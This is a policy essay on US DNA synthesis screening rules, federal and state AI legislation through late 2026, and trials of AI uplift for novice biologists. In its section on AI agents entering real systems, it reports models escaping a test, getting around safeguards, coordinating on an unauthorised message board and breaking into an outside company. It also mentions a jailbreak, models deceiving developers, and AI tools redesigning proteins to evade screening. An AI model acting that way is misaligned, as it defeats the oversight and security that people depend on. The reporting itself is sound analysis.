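Officials had a fair technical reason for caution. In the same year, the National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous. Screeners had to rely on lists of regulated pathogens, and a strict law would have depended on the same lists. The voluntary approach also seemed to be working. A 2015 review found that most companies followed the guidance, though it noted that a funding condition would give them a stronger incentive.

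Little happened for several years after that. In January 2018 Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House began reviewing the guidance that year but let the review lapse. The health department restarted the review in August 2020 and finished it in October 2023. The new guidance was still voluntary, though it covered RNA as well as DNA, sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, and the manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

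### A requirement withdrawn and replaced

President Biden's order on AI, also issued in October 2023, gave screening its first real force by directing the White House science office to write a screening framework and agencies to make compliance a condition of research funding. Concern about AI therefore led to a funding condition that the horsepox paper hadn't prompted, and again no attack preceded the change.

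The screening framework came out in April 2024, and officials revised it that September. Researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that the requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025 with screening of 200-nucleotide stretches, and that the length would drop to 50 on 13 October 2026. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the requirement was due to begin, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. It also called for a plan, due that November, to extend screening to buyers without federal funding.

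By June 2026 neither document had appeared. Epstein and colleagues found researchers confused about which rules applied. The 2024 framework had replaced the 2023 guidance without formally cancelling it, so when the framework stopped applying, some people thought the older guidance was back in effect and others thought there were no rules in effect.

The replacement, NSTM-6, arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI, a supplier can sell to federally funded researchers only if it uses a screener that NIST has verified for orders of 50 nucleotides or more. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks, whereas the 2024 framework let suppliers certify their own compliance. The health department will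 publish a list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions.

A new benchtop DNA synthesiser must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The government again enforces the rules through money. It can cut off a violator's funding and use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

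| Measure | First credible warning | Triggering event | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 2002, synthetic poliovirus | December 2006, advisory board's report | October 2010 | Never binding |
| 2024 framework | 2002 | October 2023, order on AI | April 2024 | Due April 2025, sent back in May 2025 |
| NSTM-6 | 2002 | May 2025, Order 14292 | November 2026 | In stages, fully in October 2027 |
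| Law covering all buyers | 2002 | None so far | Not adopted | None |

If NSTM-6 stays on schedule, the funding condition will be fully in force almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended it in 2006. The change of administration accounts for part of the recent delay, since the 2024 framework would have introduced 50-nucleotide screening in October 2026, a year before its replacement will. The replacement uses independent checks instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances, which may justify the extra year if the checks happen.

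That depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomed the policy, told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money (summarised in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). His worry has a precedent, since Biden's order also told NIST to write technical specifications for screening, and NIST hadn't produced them when Trump revoked the order fifteen months later.

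In the same article, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, called the policy a worthwhile start but criticised its vague wording and length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines already in laboratories but doesn't require them to.

### Bills that would cover everyone

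*A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, so rules tied to that funding don't cover it. The more serious gap is people outside research altogether, such as Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria by mail and had no grant. Under NSTM-6, officials should encourage suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI finds nothing in it that would make suppliers do so.

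Members of Congress have introduced bills on DNA synthesis screening since 2023, but none has become law. That July, Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, the first bill to propose mandatory standards. The same week, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act. A narrower bipartisan bill, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would have had NIST develop technical standards for screening. In April 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats wrote to the White House asking for mandatory screening, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

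The most ambitious attempt so far is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and tests in which someone poses as an attacker. Hopkins calls it the first bipartisan bill to impose screening on the private sector.

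On 3 June an open letter urged Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, technologists, national-security experts and former White House officials among the signers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, according to Leodex's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Congress to regulate synthetic DNA sales*. AI companies have an interest in safeguards that others must operate, but that interest doesn't make screening and record-keeping any less useful.

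A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November NTI was asking the sponsors and committee leaders to combine the two bills into one that covers all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whoever their customers are. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against sequences designed by AI.

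NTI aims for the combined bill to pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Agencies often miss their deadlines, but even if Congress passed a bill in spring 2027 and Commerce met its deadline, the rules would not arrive until spring 2028.

### Two tests of the voluntary system

In a 2024 study that Epstein and colleagues describe, Esvelt and two coauthors tested existing screening by placing disguised orders with 38 suppliers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirty-six suppliers were willing to provide them, including 12 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders.

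The consortium called the study misleading. It argued that the companies knew the orders came from people connected with well-known MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that a stranger could have bought the same fragments, but it is less reassuring about insiders. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was an Army scientist whose credentials would have satisfied any supplier. The objection also doesn't apply to the 24 companies outside the consortium, unless they checked the customer just as carefully.

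The second test was of software rather than companies. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer detected them. The team then helped to develop a patch, and in a second round the updated software flagged all but 3% of the dangerous sequences. The test measured whether software detected the redesigned sequences, not whether the proteins would still do harm.

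Companies could fix this weakness without waiting for a law, because people who run the screening helped find it. But a patch protects only the companies that install it. Interviews with 18 companies that screen, published in 2024, found that their methods and sensitivity varied considerably, and the interviewers blamed a lack of standard oversight. If NIST's verification works as planned, it should help with this for federally funded orders.

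### Why there is still no law

In August 2026 quintic, who admits to having little background in policy, gave the most common explanation, which is that passing a law takes sustained effort and Congress has no reason to prioritize this one without a crisis or a warning shot. According to quintic, many members of Congress hadn't known before the June letter that freely available AI tools could design dangerous new proteins.

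The record supports this explanation for some of the years since 2002. Nobody in government made a concerted effort to update the 2010 guidance until 2018, and the 2018 review soon lapsed. This looks like neglect, which an attack would surely have ended.

The claim fits the years since 2020 less well. Hopkins counts three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Attention rose sharply without any attack, partly because of the pandemic and worry about AI. But the 18 actions include letters, strategy papers and five bills that haven't passed, and only the 2024 framework set terms for people buying DNA. Hopkins uses Kingdon's theory to conclude that a policy window is open. If so, it has been open for a long time by Kingdon's standards, and Congress still hasn't acted.

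A crowded schedule is part of the reason. Hopkins notes that Congress has been passing fewer bills than ever, and that disputes between parties and committees endanger even bipartisan bills. But limited floor time can't yet be delaying S. 3741, because in August the bill was still waiting for its committee to consider amendments and vote. The Risky Research Review Act has passed that stage twice.

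Jurisdiction may explain more. Screening involves public health, commerce, technical standards and law enforcement, so several committees can claim an interest in it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) records one hearing, and the House Science Committee's *Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) announces another, nine months later. Having two interested committees could add support or lead to a dispute over who is in charge. There is no public sign of a dispute over these bills, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

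Jurisdiction has also limited the executive branch. Order 14292 called for a way to reach buyers who don't receive federal funding, but eighteen months later NSTM-6 gave those buyers encouragement but no requirements. Officials evidently didn't find an existing power they were willing to use.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Smaller companies screen less consistently than large ones, and Hopkins warns that a law could entrench the large firms, which can more easily afford to comply. However, two nonprofit projects already give screening software away. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that the market is too competitive and fragmented for a few firms to capture the regulator. ARI is campaigning for a mandate, but its argument is consistent with what the companies say. Firms that screen complain that they have to compete with firms that save money by not screening, and a law would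 remove that disadvantage.

Companies have been less supportive of state laws. In 2021 Maryland considered a bill that would have required suppliers to be certified and fined those that weren't up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council opposed it, partly because it wanted a single federal rule rather than different rules in each state, and the bill's supporters withdrew it. Industry support for a federal law can therefore delay state laws while Congress does nothing.

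Some experts also doubt that screening matters much. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers it largely for show, since universities already supervise their researchers and making a pathogen takes skills that nobody can buy online. Gronvall supports screening but points out that there are other ways to alter DNA, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These doubts may make legislators less eager to spend time on a screening bill, but they give little reason to vote against one that costs little.

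The last objection is that an attacker could buy abroad. More than 700 companies worldwide supply synthetic DNA, and only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). IFP estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. An American law couldn't achieve that alone, but it would also affect foreign suppliers, because American customers buy perhaps 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and companies that wanted their business would have to comply. Hopkins estimates that such a law could cover about half of all orders worldwide. China has no national screening policy, but its largest suppliers have already joined the consortium.

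Other governments haven't been much quicker. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it in 2027. The EU may well have a law before the United States does, but the proposal came 23 years after the synthetic poliovirus.

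## How Washington has responded to advanced AI since 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was mainly about AI, though it was also the first to tie DNA screening to research funding. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they trained a very powerful model and what their safety tests had found. This reporting rule was anticipatory, since nobody had yet used AI to cause a disaster, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

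### A lower threshold for biological models

The order used the amount of computing that went into training a model as a measure of its power. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological design tools are far smaller than chatbots, so a threshold chosen for chatbots would miss them.

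Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers released it openly in February 2025, is a good example. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of pieces of training data, and then by six. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

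$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

Evo 2's training compute is about 22 times the biological threshold but only a forty-fifth of the general one. Later rules have mostly kept only the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law uses it to define frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The main House bill of 2026 does the same, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A model trained with as much compute as Evo 2 falls outside both definitions.

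The reporting duty never became a lasting rule. The Commerce Department proposed detailed requirements in September 2024 but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Much of Biden's other work on AI safety relied on cooperation. For example, developers didn't have to follow the AI Safety Institute's guidelines for preventing misuse of their models, described in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

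Congress had a chance to write some of this into law. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024). One would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. Another, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, required websites to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. It became law in May 2025, and in August 2026 it was still the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills. The institute bill had not passed, and a House draft had incorporated its text, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

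The comparison fits the complaint about reactive lawmaking well, because victims of the fake and stolen images could tell Congress about harm they had suffered, while the institute's supporters could mostly describe possible future harms.

### The states go first

The Trump administration worried more about losing to China than about moving too fast. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to remove rules that slow developers down, but it also called for institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate leading models for biological and other security risks. Screening suited an administration that didn't want to regulate AI models, because it restricts what an attacker can buy without restricting the models themselves.

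Earlier that month Congress had considered stopping the states from regulating AI. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that supporters argued a patchwork of state and local laws was holding back the industry in its competition with China. Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, worked out a compromise, but Blackburn backed out. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a tax bill, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

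California's legislature passed a strict AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53. The largest developers must now publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

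No disaster preceded either law. In both states, one party controls the legislature and the governorship, and a simple majority can pass a bill, so fewer people could block the laws. This suggests that American lawmakers can act before harm occurs when there are fewer veto points. However, both laws mainly require disclosure, which costs a large AI company very little.

SB 53's reporting rules also mostly apply after harm has occurred. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it.

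President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, before New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. She signed it anyway, and Illinois legislators still passed their own frontier-model bill in 2026. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

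The White House still wanted Congress to replace the state laws with one national standard, and it sent congressional leaders an outline in March 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked for a law "this year", according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*.

### Mythos and the June order

For months before April 2026, the administration dismissed concerns that AI threatened national security. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what officials said and did afterwards.

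The president planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing after technology leaders had gathered at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). He said the order might "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, and others in the industry (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

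Trump signed a weaker version of the order, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. It invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also sets up classified tests of what models can do and a partnership with critical infrastructure operators to find and repair software flaws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order disclaims any plan for compulsory licensing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that it could still become the basis for stricter oversight.

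The White House went from a demonstration to a signed order in about two months, which is quick, and it acted without waiting for an attack. But it was responding to the danger of hacking, and that is what the order addresses. Because the order's reviews are voluntary, it also doesn't restore the duty to report large biological models.

### Ninety minutes over Fable

Ten days after disclaiming any licensing regime, the government imposed a license requirement on two models that Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had called the Treasury secretary, and the administration then told Anthropic to fix a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The department then banned foreign nationals, wherever they were,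 from using the models without a license. Anthropic had no good way to tell which of its many users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what led to the demand. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that officials had given no earlier sign that they considered the models a threat. A senior official said that the company had not taken the problem seriously enough, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports both versions.

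The legal basis was doubtful as well. Export controls normally apply when goods, software or technical information go to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable types a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it an unsettled question whether that counts as exporting anything. No court ruled on it, because Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the models with Anthropic, and the company restored access, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes. (S&P Global calls the reversal partial.)

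The government could hardly have acted faster, but no statute defined a dangerous model, specified what evidence officials needed or set out how a company could appeal. Officials used a trade law in a way its drafters probably never considered, and they largely reversed their action within three weeks.

### A framework that nobody outside may read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary reviews, and they met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed the framework was complete but would not describe it. The next day officials went through it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

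The White House doesn't plan to publish its AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The known details come from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and that it excludes open models, which anyone can download. Attendees at the August meeting weren't allowed to photograph the document, so some companies have been working from memory.

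The government has sensible reasons to keep parts of its AI rulebook secret, since anyone who knew exactly how it tests for hacking ability would also know what it doesn't test for. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which models the rulebook covers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained of being left out, and that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". LaCasse reports that by 10 September more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain them.

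The exclusion of open models matters especially for biology because it leaves out design tools such as Evo 2. Once people have downloaded a model, no one can recall it, even after a later review.

### AI agents enter real companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped during a test. According to Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, OpenAI's agents had got around their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta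 and Google had confirmed similar cases.

These were warning shots, a phrase that Wiener, who wrote SB 53, used in a joint statement with the lead sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws (New York State Assembly, 2026). The legislators asked AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down until safety research catches up.

The incidents also exposed a gap in the White House framework. It covers the review of models shortly before release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Officials completed the final version in early August, after OpenAI's disclosure. It had no process for companies to report such incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

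### The administration's case for light rules

The White House has better arguments for a voluntary system than its critics usually admit. A handful of companies make the most advanced models, and they attended the August meeting. Agencies built the review process in 60 days, whereas an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years. Officials can change a voluntary framework as soon as they learn that it tests for the wrong thing. A statute that fixed the threshold at 10²⁶ operations would cover a shrinking share of the danger as developers learned to train capable models with less computing.

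Delay can also do harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them first, and holding it back for 90 days would deny hospitals and power companies that help. If Chinese developers caught up in the meantime, American rules wouldn't bind them. The Fable case is also a reason for caution about giving officials more power over AI. They shut the product down worldwide with an unannounced letter, over a problem that turned out to be manageable within weeks.

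The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary, so it works best with companies already inclined to be careful. Participation can delay a developer by up to a month while competitors constantly release new models, and if one company stops taking part, the others will have reason to reconsider. The president can also cancel the framework, as he cancelled Biden's order.

The Fable episode can also be read the opposite way, because light rules seem to have led to improvised coercion, which neither the administration nor the industry wanted. Officials used export controls because they had no ordinary procedure for a model they thought was dangerous. A statute with a clear standard and a right of appeal might have produced a slower but better decision.

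The federal response to advanced AI has gone furthest on cybersecurity. An AI model's hacking ability is fairly easy to demonstrate, since the model can find a real flaw that engineers then repair. The 2026 policies on risky biological research and DNA screening apply mainly to laboratories and DNA suppliers with some connection to federal funding. Federal law still doesn't require developers to test whether their chatbots would help someone make a pathogen.

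### What Congress proposed in 2026

Congress did not lack bills. Members had introduced dozens on AI by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These are the main proposals on catastrophic risk:

| Proposal | First public | What it would do | Stage by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Autumn 2025 | Make developers submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release | Bill |
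| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Set duties for large developers and block state rules on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Require audits and incident reports, with narrower limits on state laws | Referred to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model slowed or shut down | Introduced |
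| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | September 2026 | Create a duty to prevent catastrophe and let the government block a release | No agreed text |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the Great American AI Act. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Industry, labor and civil-society groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

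The sponsors then introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. This was days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the text reflected seven weeks of revision, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The sponsors had tightened deadlines, added an emergency power and limited the override of state laws to three specific functions. This fits Kingdon's account, since the proposal was ready before the event that drew attention to it. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, responded directly to the break-in. In August he was seeking to add language on how developers must contain their models and to get a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

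The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill would also start three rulemakings, each with a 180-day deadline. Agencies missed more than a hundred deadlines in the first year of the Dodd-Frank Act, so developers would probably not face the bill's full requirements until a few years after it passed.

Obernolte said that Congress must keep pace "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan,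 Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

The House did pass a bill that same day on who pays for the electricity that data centers use, the Associated Press reported. Voters can see what they pay for electricity, so this is slight evidence that floor time goes to harms people already feel, though the bill may also have been easier to agree on.

### How the Senate talks stalled

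The Senate talks are a better test because the people in them could schedule a vote. John Thune is majority leader, Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar is a senior Democrat. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so this was one of the few federal efforts in 2026 that made biology a main concern.

The three had come close to a bill before, but disagreements with Anthropic stopped it. The company wanted developers to be required to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity this decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold,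 2026) reports that some lawmakers were "jolted awake". The following Monday, AI-related shares fell around the world after the heads of several large companies called for slower development.

A draft Senate AI bill would have required developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block a model's release, subject to challenge in federal court. Attention to the issue was very high even though no one had been hurt, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety rules. But senators disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

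The draft would also have overridden state laws. But a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate on 16 September that the government, not companies, should set binding standards and that states should stay free to go further. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In October the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

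This sequence counts against the idea that Congress fails to act only because it isn't paying attention. The warnings revived the talks, but the senators still couldn't agree on what the bill should do. A disaster might have ended their disagreement, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended the disagreement over oil-spill bills. It is also too early to call Congress slow by its own standards, since it took 17 months after the spill to pass the oil-spill law, and December 2026 is only eight months after the announcement of Mythos.

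### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. AI was newly prominent in the campaign, mostly as an issue of jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation was much more likely than before. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

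The outgoing Congress could still legislate. On 3 December the president signed a bipartisan law on permits for pipelines, power plants and other infrastructure. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that took work throughout that Congress. A crowded calendar therefore can't be the whole reason that no frontier AI law had passed by early December, when members still disagreed about AI.

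Any AI bill in the table that does not pass in the last weeks of the session expires in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new committee chairs. They will still need the signature of a president who prefers voluntary rules, or a two-thirds vote in both houses. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power. According to LaCasse, Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI could be an obstacle.

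## Whether biological misuse would give a usable warning

Waiting for visible harm works tolerably well when the first harm is small and officials can tell what caused it. Steamboat explosions met both conditions, though Congress was slow to act. An attack with an AI-assisted pathogen might meet neither. A lot depends on how much current models would help an attacker, and the evidence on that has improved over the past two years but is still mixed.

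### What trials and tests have found

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave a random half access to the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups could use ordinary websites. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

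The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

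The finding that AI made "no significant difference" can sound more reassuring than it should. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

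Results on computer-based tasks look quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who worked without AI.

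SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tracks AI models with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests into one score. The tests cover skills such as solving laboratory problems and writing code to run laboratory machines. Scores have risen steadily over successive generations of models, and the leading models have outscored human experts on the index's tests. One test asks about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The best model in the test's original study scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

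Many models now refuse dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. In one assessment, SecureBio found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. Someone who got past a model's safeguards might find it more capable than its score suggests.

### Why high scores may not mean success in a laboratory

Experts write the test questions in technical language and give the model the details it needs. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the chatbots often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than those without it. Biology also involves skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful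 than any single chatbot.

Some of the gap may come from people using the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the chatbot to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. But in the laboratory trial, the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

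AI could help people greatly on a test yet make no visible difference in a trial. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI raises a novice's chance of producing a sound plan from 20% to 80%, but only 2% of people with a sound plan can carry it out. The chance of success then rises from 0.4% to 1.6%. A trial with 75 people in each group would probably have about one success with AI and none without it, too few to tell the groups apart. But if a thousand people were trying, the expected number of successes would rise from four to 16.

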